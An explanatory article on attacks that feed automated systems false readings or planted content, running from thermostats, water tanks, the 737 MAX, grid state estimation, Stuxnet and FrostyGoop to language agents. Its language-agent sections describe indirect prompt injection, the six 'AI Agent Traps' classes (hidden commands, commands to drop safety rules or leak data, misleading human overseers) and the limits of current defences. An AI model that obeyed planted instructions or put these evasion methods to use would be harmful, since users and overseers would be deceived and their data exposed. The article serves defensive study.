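# Attacks that change an agent's environment so that its own rules cause harm

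## How correct rules can be made to cause harm

In environment manipulation, an attacker changes the information an automated system receives, or the surroundings it works in, without touching the system itself. The system's normal operation then does the damage. Engineers have worried about such attacks on power grids, water works and factories for well over a decade. Computer scientists encountered the same problem around 2023, when companies began to connect language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to browsers, email accounts and other tools. The two fields have mostly separate literatures and vocabularies. Industrial plants have a record of real incidents, while much of what researchers know about language models comes from experiments.

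### A thermostat with ice on its sensor

A household thermostat is about the simplest system that anyone could attack in this way. When set to 20°C, its only rule is to run the boiler below that temperature and stop it otherwise. If somebody packs ice around the sensor, the ice holds it at 4°C, so the boiler keeps running even as the room passes 25°C and then 30°C. Yet the thermostat has no fault. The sensor measures its own temperature correctly, the switch closes when it should, and the rule is the one the owner wanted.

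The thermostat is an *agent*, meaning any system that reads its surroundings and acts on them by a rule. This rule is its *policy*, which may be written by hand or learned. An *observation* is what the agent reads, and the *world state* is the way things actually are. When the world is in state *s*, the agent receives an observation *o* that normally depends on *s*, and the policy π picks an action *a* = π(*o*). The action changes *s*, and the cycle starts again. Because the policy takes only *o* as input, the thermostat responds to the temperature of its sensor rather than that of the room, and its policy works only as long as the two stay close.

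Ice on the sensor gives the agent a *false reading*, a measurement that does not match the physical world. When someone causes a false reading deliberately, engineers call it false data injection.

An attacker could also change the conditions that the sensor measures without tampering with the sensor. Suppose the thermostat is in the hallway and someone props the hallway window open in January. The thermostat correctly reads 12°C, so the boiler runs all night and the bedrooms, behind closed doors, become unbearably hot. Even the most careful check of the sensor would find nothing wrong. The policy fails because it assumes that the hallway and the bedrooms warm up together.

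A *planted instruction*, usually called indirect prompt injection, is a command hidden in content that an agent reads while working. It requires a more complex agent than a thermostat, which can't receive commands this way because it takes in only a temperature. If the owner replaces the thermostat with a language-model assistant that checks the weather forecast before setting the heating, whoever controls the forecast page can add a command addressed to the assistant.

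These routes can overlap. *AI Agent Traps* (Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) compares agents that browse the web to self-driving cars that encounter tampered road signs. The sign really has changed and the camera records it accurately, but the sign gives false information about the road. The same overlap occurs all the time on the web, because a page is both part of the world an agent acts in and the agent's reading of that world. For language models, it is more useful to ask whether the attacker's content contains a command. Content that contains no command, but is untrue in a way that changes which action appears right, is a *false fact*.

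*How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) tests two attacks on an agent's judgment. One puts misleading passages, in styles from scholarly to gossipy, among the documents the agent retrieves, and the other exploits the way it follows links from page to page. For the misleading passages, the paper counts a failure only when the agent gives a wrong verdict, so an agent that recognises its uncertainty and declines to answer has not failed. This seems the right way to score agents when the input itself is bad.

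### The control loop in a plant

An *industrial control system* runs a physical process through many cycles like the thermostat's. For example, a pump may have to keep a tank half full. A sensor measures the level. A *programmable logic controller* (PLC), a small industrial computer, reads the measurement, runs its program and sets its outputs, typically many times a second. The outputs drive actuators, here the pump motor and perhaps a valve. An operator in a control room watches the level on a screen, changes the target when necessary and can take over by hand. Dangerous processes also have a *safety instrumented system*, a separate controller whose only task is to shut the process down when it becomes dangerous.

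If the level reading sticks just below the target, the PLC keeps the pump running. The operator's screen gets its number from the PLC, so it also shows a tank slightly under half full, and even an attentive operator has no reason to step in. The safety instrumented system can still prevent an overflow if it has its own level sensor. If it shares the PLC's sensor, a single false reading defeats the controller, the operator and the safety system.

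### The Boeing 737 MAX

The best-documented case of this mechanism involved no attacker. Boeing equipped the 737 MAX with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) became high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer at the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one.

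On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta with a replacement left sensor that was wrong by about 21 degrees. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, the Indonesian investigators, traces the error to a faulty calibration during an earlier repair, which nobody noticed when mechanics installed the part. At one point in the flight, the left sensor gave 18 degrees nose up and the right one 3 degrees nose down. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain trimmed it back up, and MCAS pushed it down again. KNKT's timeline lists at least 17 such activations in just over four minutes. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

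Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. According to Ethiopia's official report, the EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the most probable cause was repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, an automated flight-control function that was acting on an erroneous angle-of-attack input.

The repetition was part of the rule. According to the American regulator's review of the aircraft (FAA, 2020), MCAS reset whenever a pilot released the electric trim switch, and five seconds later it issued a new nose-down command if the high reading persisted. Each command moved the stabilizer a fixed amount from its current position, so the movements could add up until the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the control column.

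MCAS worked as designed in the sense that it applied its rule to the sensor reading it received, but it had no check on that reading. KNKT calls activations of this kind "unintended", and certainly nobody at Boeing wanted them, but the investigators place the fault in the design. They list the reliance on a single sensor among the contributing factors and add that this reliance met all certification requirements.

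Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds, but neither the flight manuals nor the training mentioned MCAS. An alert for disagreement between the two sensors should have been standard, but it worked only on aircraft whose airline had chosen an optional indicator, and Lion Air had not. The two sensors' readings differed by 21 degrees from the take-off roll onward, but the software's rule did not use this evidence of a false reading, and the crew was not shown it. The crew of the previous flight, on the same aircraft with the same bad sensor, had landed safely without diagnosing the sensor. They had switched off the electric stabilizer trim, which the automatic system needed in order to act.

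Boeing's later software compares the two sensors and, according to KNKT, does not activate MCAS if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more. The FAA says MCAS may also now activate only once for each high-angle event and must stop while the pilots still have enough control to counter it. The comparison can show that one sensor is wrong, though not which one, and it would miss two sensors that were wrong in the same way. Accidents seldom cause such matching errors, but an attacker may try to, so a design that handles broken sensors well may still be vulnerable to attack.

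### How a language agent works

A *language agent* is a language model that can call tools, such as a browser, an email account or a control interface, to carry out a task. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay this month's invoices. Software combines the developer's standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the user's request into one text, which the model continues. If the model writes a tool call, such as a request to open the inbox, the software carries it out and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from there. This repeats until the task is finished.

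Everything the agent reads, including the developer's rules, the user's request and an email from a stranger, therefore arrives in one stream of text. Developers mark where each part came from and train models to give a user's words more weight than a stranger's, but this separation depends largely on what the model has learned. In the tank example, the PLC's program enforces the separation by treating the level input as a number, so an attacker who controls that input can make the number false but cannot turn it into a new program.

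### Is a planted instruction part of the agent's own rules?

In most cases of environment manipulation, unlike in ordinary malfunction, the system does what it was designed to do with the information it receives, including measurements. This is true of the iced thermostat and MCAS. It is also true of a language agent that sends a payment to the wrong account because the supplier record it was supposed to consult contained a false account number. Whether it is true of an agent that follows planted instructions is open to dispute.

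One can argue that the agent does follow its own rules. A language model's policy was produced by training, not written down, and much of that training rewarded the model for following instructions in text. A model that finds an instruction on a web page and carries it out is using the same ability that its user relies on, and its parameters haven't changed since the developer set them. Franklin and colleagues lean toward this view when they write that a trap "weaponises the agent's own capabilities against it". They also treat attacks that extract private data as a case of the "confused deputy", a computer security term for a program that someone else tricks into misusing its legitimate authority.

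The opposite view is that an agent that obeys a web page is breaking its rules, because developers want it to take orders from its user and treat the page as material to read. They train for this and record a failure when the model obeys the page, which they would not do if the rule were to obey any text. Elsewhere in the same paper, Franklin and colleagues describe traps as "subverting its intended purpose" and as forcing unauthorised actions, which fits this view better. On this view, the obedient model is more like a thermostat with a defective switch than one with ice on its sensor.

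The disagreement is mostly about the word "rule". If a rule is whatever a system does with its inputs, then every system always follows its rules, even a broken thermostat, and asking whether it did is pointless. The test therefore has to refer to the design. An agent whose developer meant it to ignore commands in web pages fails the test when it obeys one. The test is harder to apply when a user asks an agent to go through an inbox and do what the messages request. Following commands in content is then part of the job, and an agent that carries out a malicious request may have done exactly as designed. For learned policies, the specification is often vague enough that reasonable people could classify the same incident differently.

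The choice affects which remedies can work. If obeying a planted instruction is a defect in the policy, better training could in principle remove it. A more precise switch would not help the iced thermostat, because the room would overheat just as fast. Protection there has to come from better information or from limits on what the agent can do. Planted instructions count as environment manipulation on either view, since the attacker doesn't alter the agent. But a success rate for planted instructions may partly measure how well a model distinguishes orders from information, a problem that doesn't arise for the tank's PLC.

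### Attacks that fall outside

An intruder who rewrites a PLC's program has replaced the policy, so the resulting harm no longer comes from a correct rule. Real attacks can combine the two methods. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, altered controller code and also showed operators normal-looking readings. For a language model, the equivalent of rewriting the code is poisoning the training data. The attacker corrupts the examples the model learns from, and the model enters service with a policy its developer never intended.

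A user's own jailbreak, a prompt that the user writes to get a model past its safety restrictions, is also a different attack, because the attacker is the person who sets the task and the agent's environment plays no part. Franklin and colleagues make the same distinction between direct jailbreaks and those that an attacker embeds in a web page for a visiting agent to find.

Memory is hard to classify as part of the agent or part of its environment. Many language agents keep notes from one session to the next, and a false note can affect behaviour weeks later, much as a change to the agent would. It makes sense to count the notes as part of the environment as long as the policy that reads them stays the same.

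### The six classes in *AI Agent Traps*

Franklin and colleagues classify attacks made through a language agent's environment by the part of the agent's working cycle they target. They call this the first systematic framework for such attacks.

| Class | Target | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | Hides commands where software reads and people do not look, such as page code or image data |
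| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | Slants wording, framing or apparent authority, mostly without an overt command |
| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | Places fabrications in documents or notes that the agent will consult, or corrupts the examples and feedback from which it learns during use |
| Behavioural control | Action | Gives explicit commands, for instance to drop safety rules, send out private data or start helper agents that serve the attacker |
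| Systemic | Many agents at once | Uses shared signals, scattered fragments or fake identities to turn the agents' interaction into a failure |
| Human-in-the-loop | The human overseer | Uses the agent's output to tire or mislead the person who approves its actions |

Content injection and behavioural control mainly plant instructions. Semantic manipulation and document poisoning are closer to planting false facts, although the paper also counts some malicious commands disguised as a security exercise as semantic manipulation. A few entries are partly attacks on the agent itself, since corrupted feedback can alter the policy of an agent that keeps learning while in use, and stories about a model's personality can reach its successors through training data.

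The systemic class contains the attacks most similar to the physical cases. Franklin and colleagues cite attacks on navigation apps in which fake users supply false traffic data and herd real drivers into a single chokepoint. The false data is effectively a false reading. The paper also cites the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when one large automated sell order set off a spiral among high-frequency trading programs. Those programs reacted to real prices, so the Flash Crash resembles the open-window case. Human-in-the-loop traps put the overseer in the same position as the operator whose screen repeats a bad number.

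The evidence behind the classes is uneven. For content injection, the paper cites a test on 280 web pages in which hidden instructions changed a model's summary in 15 to 29% of cases, depending on the model. For attacks that misdirect a system of several agents into running harmful code or leaking data, it cites success rates of 58 to 90%. These figures come from different set-ups that define success differently, so ranking the classes by them would be a mistake. Franklin and colleagues call systemic and human-in-the-loop traps "more theoretical". Franklin made a stronger claim on social media, writing that every type has documented proof-of-concept attacks, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"*. The paper's wording is the safer guide, because a proof of concept can be one demonstration under conditions that the attacker chose. Many of the categories also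 still have no standard benchmark, so nobody can say how well the agents now in use would resist them.

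## What theory says a deceived controller can detect

The 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, and comparing them would have shown that one was wrong. Most plants have few duplicate sensors, but physics relates the readings of different instruments. For example, the flow of water into a tank affects the tank's level. Control engineers have long used these relationships to find broken instruments. Since about 2009, they have also proved what the same checks can and cannot detect when an attacker is trying to pass them.

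### The residual test on a water tank

In an example with invented numbers, a tank has a floor area of one square metre, so each litre of water raises the level by 1 mm. One meter measures the flow in, another the flow out, and a gauge measures the level. Water enters at 10 litres a minute and leaves at 6, so the level should rise by 4 mm a minute. If the gauge read 500 mm at the start, it should read 540 mm ten minutes later. If it reads 541 mm instead, the 1 mm difference is the *residual*, the gap between a measurement and what a model of the process predicts.

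Instruments are never exact, so the alarm goes off only when the residual exceeds a threshold, here 5 mm. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) describes the standard design, in which engineers choose the threshold to keep false alarms below an acceptable rate. An attacker can therefore send any false reading that keeps the residual under 5 mm without setting off the alarm.

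Suppose an attacker wants the tank to overflow and freezes the gauge at 500 mm. After ten minutes the residual is 40 mm and the alarm goes off. The operators know something is wrong, but not which instrument is giving false readings. The residual would be the same if the inflow meter read 4 litres a minute too high or the outflow meter read 4 litres a minute too low.

If the attacker also makes the outflow meter show 10 litres a minute, the residual disappears. The real water level rises by 240 mm an hour, but better statistics wouldn't help, because a tank with equal flows and a steady level of 500 mm would produce exactly the same three readings.

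A second level gauge, on its own cable and out of the attacker's reach, makes the attack detectable again. After ten minutes it reads 540 mm, while the frozen gauge reads 500 mm. The attacker could still add the same amount to both flow readings without raising an alarm, but could no longer hide the rising water. It matters which reading is out of reach, because the inflow meter was correct throughout the attack and made no difference. The attacker could make the other two readings consistent with it.

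Qadeer, Murguia and colleagues tried this on two connected tanks in a real water-treatment testbed (*Multistage Downstream Attack Detection in a Cyber Physical System*). Their attacker knew the process model and the alarm settings. At the first tank, false level readings got past both a detector that checked each residual separately and one that summed residuals over time to catch small, persistent errors. Detectors at the second tank still caught the attack, because water flows from the first tank into the second and the model includes this connection. However, the attacker falsified only the first tank's readings. An attacker who could alter the readings at both tanks might have been able to make them agree with each other.

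### Undetectable false data in a power grid

A power grid has far more instruments than a tank, and its operators run a similar test on them. Through *state estimation*, a control centre works out the condition of the whole grid from its meter readings. In the simplified linear version, the readings *z* depend on the state *x* through

*z* = *Hx* + *e*

where *H* is a table of numbers describing how the grid is connected and *e* is ordinary measurement error. In the tank, *x* would be the two flows and *z* the three readings, with the level's rate of rise equal to inflow minus outflow. Software finds the state *x̂* that fits the readings best and raises an alarm if the remaining gap, the size of *z* − *Hx̂*, exceeds a threshold.

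Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that this alarm has a blind spot. If the attacker's changes to the readings have the form *Hc*, for any *c*, the best-fitting state moves from *x̂* to *x̂* + *c*, and the gap becomes

(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

which is what it was before the attack. Readings that passed the test before will pass it again, and the control centre's picture of the grid is now wrong by *c*. The false readings are those the grid would have produced in a different condition, just as the altered tank readings were those of a steady tank.

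Power engineers already had methods for dealing with several related bad measurements at once, but Liu and colleagues pointed out that all of them used the same alarm to decide whether anything was wrong, so an attack that didn't set off the alarm could get past them all. In simulations on a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, an attacker usually needed to control only 10 to give one chosen part of the state a chosen false value.

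The proof also indicates what to protect. Bobba and colleagues (2010) showed in *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* that defenders can detect these attacks if and only if they protect a set of "basic measurements", roughly a set sufficient to determine the whole state. In the three-instrument tank, any two readings form such a set because they determine the third. A grid operator therefore doesn't need to secure every meter, but securing a few at random may not help. Researchers are still studying the blind spot, for instance in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (2026).

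### Replayed readings and the added random signal

An attacker normally needs knowledge of the plant to make false readings consistent. An attacker without it can record genuine readings and play them back later. *Secure control against replay attacks* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2009) analyses an attacker who takes over the sensors while the plant is running steadily, records their readings for a while, then replays them while interfering with the process.

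The residual test can miss a replay because readings from a steady process change little from hour to hour. If the tank level has stayed near 500 mm all day, the model predicts about 500 mm, and a recording from the morning shows about the same. An untouched gauge would expose the replay, but here the attacker controls every sensor.

The remedy is for the controller to add a small random signal, now usually called a *watermark*, to its own commands, so that each hour differs in a way the attacker can't predict. In the tank, it might run the pump slightly faster or slower each minute according to a secret list of random numbers. The real level then wobbles slightly in a pattern the controller can predict. A recording from the morning contains the morning's wobbles rather than the current ones, so the residual grows. The watermark makes control slightly worse even when there is no attack, because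 the pump no longer runs at the speed the controller would otherwise choose.

Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues call this approach active detection. Passive tests, which only analyse the readings that arrive, can fail against an intelligent attacker, so the defender changes the system to reveal the attack. They also discuss a "moving target" defence, which alters how the system behaves so that an attacker's model of the plant goes out of date. This helps against consistent false data as well as replays.

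A watermark works only if the attacker can't reproduce its effects. In *Revisiting a Watermark Based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber Physical Attacks*, Rubio-Hernán, De Cicco and García-Alfaro re-examined the security of Mo and Sinopoli's scheme and described the added signal as a form of authentication. The signal authenticates readings because only a sensor connected to the real, present process should show its pattern. But an attacker who knows the plant exactly and can read and alter every command and measurement could give false readings the right pattern too. Teixeira and colleagues class this as a covert attack, and nothing sent over those channels can reveal it.

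### When half the sensors are false

Detecting an attack is enough if the plant can safely stop. Otherwise, the controller needs to recover the plant's true state, which is harder. In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) worked out how many false sensors a defender can tolerate. They assume that the plant follows a known linear model and that the attacker can make a fixed set of sensors report any values. The defender doesn't know which sensors these are, but the others are exact. Under these assumptions, no method can guarantee recovery of the true state if half or more of the sensors are false.

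This is because the readings then have two equally good explanations. Suppose four gauges measure the level of one tank, and two read 500 mm while the others read 800 mm. Either pair could be false, so the readings can't show which level is correct. A fifth gauge would reveal the true level, as long as the attacker controlled no more than two of the five.

Real plants seldom have five gauges on one tank, so Fawzi and colleagues give a condition for sensors that measure different things. A defender can correct any *q* false sensors exactly when every possible difference in the plant's starting state would show up in more than 2*q* sensors during the period of observation. With *p* sensors in total, a difference can show up in at most *p* of them, so *q* must be less than *p*/2. Longer observation can raise the number of false sensors that a defender can correct, but only until the number of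 time steps equals the number of variables in the state.

They also prove that almost all linear systems reach the maximum. But "almost all" refers to systems with arbitrary numbers in their equations, and engineers don't lay pipes and place sensors arbitrarily, so a real plant may fall short. If some change in a plant affects only one or two sensors, the defender can't correct even a single false reading there. Calculating the figure for a particular plant can also take an impractical amount of computation, since the number of sensor combinations to check doubles with each sensor added.

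A better controller can't overcome the limit either. Fawzi and colleagues show that if any controller can keep the plant stable despite the false sensors, the readings it receives must contain enough information to recover the plant's state.

Detecting false readings requires far fewer honest sensors than finding the true value. If an attacker falsifies four of five gauges that measure the same level, the fifth still gives a different reading, although nobody can tell from the readings alone which to trust. The same was true of the 737 MAX's two sensors.

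In *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks*, Wei Liu (2025) argues that a defender can sometimes recover a plant's state even when more than half of its sensors are false. In one example, four of six sensors are false, and the defender can calculate the plant's starting state from any true sensor's readings over four time steps. The same calculation gives one matching answer for the two true sensors and four different answers for the false ones, so the defender picks the answer that occurs twice. Liu says it would be very hard for an attacker to prevent this, because the false readings would have to agree with one another, which takes exact knowledge of the system and precise control of the sensors.

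The earlier result still holds, because it concerns what a defender can guarantee against every possible attack, including one with matching false readings. Liu's method in effect assumes that the false readings won't match. That assumption looks reasonable for unrelated faults or a careless attacker, but not for the well-informed attacker in the power-grid theorem.

### The nearest counterpart for language agents

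A language agent that reads emails and web pages has no equivalent of *H*. No equation connects one supplier's email with another's website, so the agent usually has no residual to calculate. Theoretical work on language agents has so far produced definitions of security rather than limits on detection.

The closest match is Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*. They compare an agent to a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a machine. A correct compiler preserves the meaning of the program, and a secure agent should likewise turn the user's intent into actions that match it, even if some of what it reads is hostile. They break this down into four properties:

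- *Instruction integrity*: every action can be traced to an instruction from the authenticated user, or from content that the user told the agent to follow.
- *Data flow integrity*: sensitive data doesn't travel to destinations that have no right to it, for example from a password file into an outgoing email.
- *Judgment integrity*: hostile content doesn't distort the agent's decisions, even if it contains no command.
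- *Tool integrity*: each tool does what its description declares and nothing else.

A malicious tool resembles a rewritten PLC program more than a false reading, because the attacker has changed part of the machinery. The other three properties concern what the agent reads, so they apply directly to environment manipulation.

Qu and colleagues then assessed eleven defences. They rated a defence "full" if it provably enforces the property, and "partial" if it has a relevant mechanism that an attacker could feasibly get past.

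| Defence | Instruction integrity | Data flow integrity | Judgment integrity | Tool integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor, PIA-Detection | Partial | Partial | Partial | None |
| TaskShield | Partial | Partial | None | None |
| Progent | Partial | Guaranteed where a written policy applies | None | None |
| CaMeL | Full | Full | None | None |
| DRIFT | Blocks departures from the planned tool calls | Partial | None | None |
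| NemoClaw | None | None | None | Partial |
| SafeClaw-R | Partial | None | None | Partial |
| IronClaw, SeClaw, SecureClaw | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |

PromptArmor and PIA-Detection search incoming text for planted instructions, and TaskShield checks whether each tool call serves the user's goal. Progent, CaMeL and DRIFT restrict which tool calls an agent can make. CaMeL, for example, derives the sequence of calls only from the user's request. The remaining five defences are for OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that runs user-written add-ons, and several of them mainly confine those add-ons.

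The ratings come from analysing how each defence works, not from attacking it, so "partial" could cover anything from a nearly perfect filter to a very weak one. Even the defences rated "full" have drawbacks. An agent that plans without looking at untrusted content is of little use when the next step depends on that content, and someone has to write data-flow policies for each new tool.

No defence in the table fully enforces judgment integrity. Qu and colleagues explain that software can isolate and track tool calls and the origin of data because they are structured, but a judgment has to depend on untrusted content. For example, an agent can't review a scientific paper without being exposed to its content.

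### Why a false fact falls outside the formula

Qu and colleagues define judgment integrity with a formula. Let *q* be the user's request, *d* the untrusted material that the agent has to read, and *J*(*q*, *d*) its decision. An attacker makes a change δ to the material. Judgment integrity requires that

*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ δ) = *J*(*q*, *d*)

for every δ that is "task-irrelevant", meaning that it doesn't change the answer a correct reasoner would give. Their example is a paper whose author has inserted a sentence calling it the best work in the field. The research is no better than before, so the review should not change.

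The condition on δ excludes a large class of attacks. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy from the cheapest of three suppliers. Adding a sentence to one supplier's page about how experts praise its value doesn't change the prices or the right choice, so an agent that switches to that supplier violates the formula. But if an attacker changes the price on the page from €900 to €700, a careful human reading it might switch too. This change is relevant to the task, so the formula doesn't apply. The agent has obeyed no planted command, leaked no data and used no faulty tool, so all four properties hold even though the user has bought from the wrong supplier.

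On a stricter reading of the definition, the right answer would be the one that is true in the world, whatever the page shows. The false price would then count as task-irrelevant, and the agent would have to ignore it. No agent could do that from the page alone if the false page looks exactly like a true one. The grid's alarm has the same problem, because accurate instruments would give the readings shifted by *Hc* if the grid were in a different state.

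On either reading, the four properties don't solve the problem of a well-made false fact. Qu and colleagues argue that every stage of an agent's work is protected when all four hold. That seems too strong, unless protection means only that the agent reasons correctly from whatever it is given. The formula also requires consistency but not accuracy, so an agent that always bought from the same supplier, whatever the pages showed, would satisfy it perfectly.

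A quote that the supplier sent through a separate channel can expose a false price, just as a separately wired gauge exposes a false tank level. Researchers have tested gates that require independent evidence before an agent acts. Counting sources is less reliable because the half-of-sensors limit assumes a fixed number of sensors, and an attacker on the web can add pages until the false ones outnumber the true ones.

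### What the theory grants the attacker

Each of these results depends on assumptions about the attacker's access and knowledge, and none can show how often real attackers have either. Teixeira and colleagues separate advance knowledge of the system, the ability to read its data, and the ability to disrupt it. A replay requires reading and changing data but no knowledge of how the plant works, while a covert attack requires full knowledge. They noted in 2012 that most research had concentrated on attackers with a lot of all three. In one attack they analyse, an attacker with only limited knowledge of the plant can still push it into an unsafe state by adding a constant error to the data, although a detector could in principle notice.

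Liu and colleagues acknowledged that their attack is hard to carry out. The attacker needs the grid's current configuration, which changes often because of maintenance and breakdowns and is normally available only to the control centre. Many meters are in physically protected substations. Experienced operators may notice something odd that the software doesn't detect. The theorem also uses the simplified linear model, which becomes inaccurate for large grids. To pass the test in the full nonlinear model, an attacker would need the operator's current estimate of the state, which the review *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026) describes as difficult to obtain.

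Later researchers have often kept the strong assumptions on purpose. *Blending Data and Physics Against False Data Injection Attack* (2022) concedes that they may not be practical in real-time operation, but adopts them to design a defence against the strongest attacker. It also notes that an attacker could learn the grid's structure from data, though collecting the data may take hours. Assuming the strongest attacker is sensible when designing a defence, but it is a bad way to estimate risk. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) objects that outsiders rarely gain the power to alter every sensor, and that studies that overlook this can exaggerate how far an attack would reach.

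Attackers can usually gain access to language agents much more easily. Anyone who can send an email or post a product review can write something that an agent may read, without breaking into anything. But such an attacker typically doesn't control what else the agent reads, so a false price on one page may still conflict with a true price on another.

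## Industrial and navigation incidents involving false readings

False level readings have caused real overflows, although in the best-known cases nobody falsified them. Control Global's *False process sensor data can be catastrophic but are not adequately addressed* (2024), a trade blog post, describes two cases from December 2005. At Taum Sauk, a hydroelectric reservoir in Missouri, the conduit holding the level sensors had come loose from the dam, so the readings were too low. The pumps kept running, water went over the top and the reservoir collapsed. At Buncefield, an English fuel depot, the gauge on a petrol tank stuck at one value, like the gauge in the water-tank example. An independent high-level switch should have stopped the filling, but it failed too. Petrol spilled from the roof vents, and the fire that followed engulfed more than 20 tanks and injured over 40 people.

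Control Global also describes an incident at a Florida power plant with no human in the loop. One voltage sensor sent wrong values to a steam turbine's controller, and the controller responded by cycling the turbine, so its load swung by 200 megawatts. The disturbance spread through the eastern United States grid and caused a 50-megawatt swing in New England.

Deliberate attacks on industrial plants are harder to interpret than these accidents because an intruder who can change a reading can often change the controller too. In the two best-documented attacks, the intruders changed both.

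### Stuxnet at Natanz

Stuxnet, malware that security companies discovered in 2010, targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) combined an analysis of the malware's code with photographs and video of the plant's control rooms. It identified two separate attacks, and false readings played a different part in each.

A gas centrifuge spins a rotor at very high speed in a near vacuum, and too much pressure or speed can break it. Iran's centrifuges broke often, so the plant had a protection system that shut off failing machines and released excess gas, allowing enrichment to continue around them. The earlier attack targeted this system with malware that inserted itself inside the controller, between the sensor signals and the legitimate program. When the attack began, the malware recorded a short stretch of normal sensor values and fed them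 to the program repeatedly while closing valves to raise the pressure. The program kept running and detected no problem. The operators' screens and the software alarms received the same recorded values, so they showed no problem either.

This incident only partly fits the pattern of a correct rule causing harm. The legitimate program acted on false readings, but its outputs no longer reached the valves, so the harm came from the malicious code that had taken its place. The recording kept the program, the alarms and the staff from detecting the attack.

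A closer fit is a set of small pressure controllers that were meant to open a relief valve whenever the pressure got too high. Langner thinks, "with some uncertainty", that the malware altered the calibration they used to convert a sensor's electrical signal into a pressure reading. If so, every reading was in the normal range and the controllers kept the valves shut. Like the iced thermostat, they were still following the rule their engineers had chosen.

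The later attack, from 2009, changed the speed of the rotors and suspended the controller's legitimate program while it ran. Many accounts say it also replayed recorded readings, which Langner calls the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet. The suspended program normally refreshed the speed values in the controller's memory, so any screen that displayed them would have shown the last speed from before the attack. That frozen number looked right because rotor speed stays constant in normal operation. (Mo and Sinopoli's replay attack depends on the same steadiness.) With the main program suspended, only the operators and their monitoring software remained to be deceived.

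The attackers left the protection system alone this time. It would have isolated broken centrifuges and released the excess gas, as designed, and the staff would have wondered why so many machines were failing at once. The malware couldn't alter the sound of the rotors, and Langner points out that the staff could have heard large numbers of them slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection.

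The extent of the damage Stuxnet did is much less certain than how it worked. Anyone with the code can check Langner's account of the mechanism, but he calls the outcome at the plant "unclear". Nobody has published how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and the centrifuge problems international inspectors reported in 2009 could in theory have had another cause. The attackers seem to have wanted that ambiguity. Langner thinks they designed the pressure attack to wear rotors out early and avoided destroying hundreds at a time because mass destruction would have led Iranian engineers to the cause.

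*More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013) quotes an estimate that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding the attack. Much of that money paid for the pressure attack, including a working copy of the centrifuge installation that ran on real uranium gas. Control theorists often assume that an attacker has complete knowledge of the plant. Stuxnet's makers came close to that, but they had the resources of a state.

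### The heating outage in Lviv

False readings themselves seem to have cut off heating and hot water in Sykhiv, a district of about 100,000 people in Lviv, in western Ukraine. This happened on the night of 22 January 2024, in freezing weather. The next day, the heating utility said a hacker attack on its control system had caused the outage, according to LB.ua's *Lviv neighbourhood left without heating, hot water by hacker attack* (2024).

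The first detailed explanation came six months later from Dragos, an American industrial security company that had received information from Ukraine's security service, the SBU. Graham, Ahlers and O'Meara (2024) write in *Impact of FrostyGoop ICS Malware on Connected OT Systems* that the intruders made the heating controllers report inaccurate measurements, and the system then operated incorrectly. A later Dragos diagram shows in more detail how malware called FrostyGoop changed measured values inside the controllers, so that the system misread the real conditions and the heating equipment did not switch on. The false temperatures were presumably too warm, the opposite of those in the iced thermostat example.

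On this account, the intruders did not change the rule that decides when to heat, and it did what it would have done on a genuinely mild day. But they replaced the controllers' firmware, their basic software, with an older version that lacked the monitoring the utility relied on, so the staff could no longer see what was happening. MITRE's *FrostyGoop Incident* (2024), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attacks, records that the intruders changed the values with legitimate commands in Modbus, a common industrial protocol. They could do this without breaking the controllers because Modbus has no way to check who is sending a command.

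Accounts of the attack's scale conflict. Graham and colleagues report that it affected more than 600 apartment buildings and took almost two days to repair. In The Record's *FrostyGoop malware left 600 Ukrainian households without heat this winter*, an SBU spokesperson mentions "more than 600 households" and says the consequences were "quickly neutralized". LB.ua reported at the time that the city council had counted 324 heating points shut down, of which 175 were already running again and the rest were due back by the end of the day. In *Heat supply restored in Lviv's Sykhiv district after suspected hacker attack*, Kraevskaya quotes the mayor as saying that heating was back but hot water was only 30% restored.

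"Households" is probably a mistake for "buildings", since 324 heating points in a district of apartment blocks would serve far more than 600 families. Two days may be the right duration for the whole repair, including the hot water and the controllers, but Graham and colleagues also say the heating was out for two days, which doesn't fit what the mayor said.

Trout's *FrostyGoop. A second look at the Lviv heating incident* relays a more basic objection from SCADASEC, an industrial security discussion group. According to this critique, the controllers mainly read heat meters, and no clear evidence shows them controlling anything. If that were true, a false measurement could not have moved a valve. The critique also holds that the only link between FrostyGoop and this make of controller is a network address, which belongs to a device in Romania. Trout sells network protection for factories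 and reports the critique second-hand, so it warrants some caution. However, Graham and colleagues quote the manufacturer's instructions, which describe the devices as made for process control in district heating.

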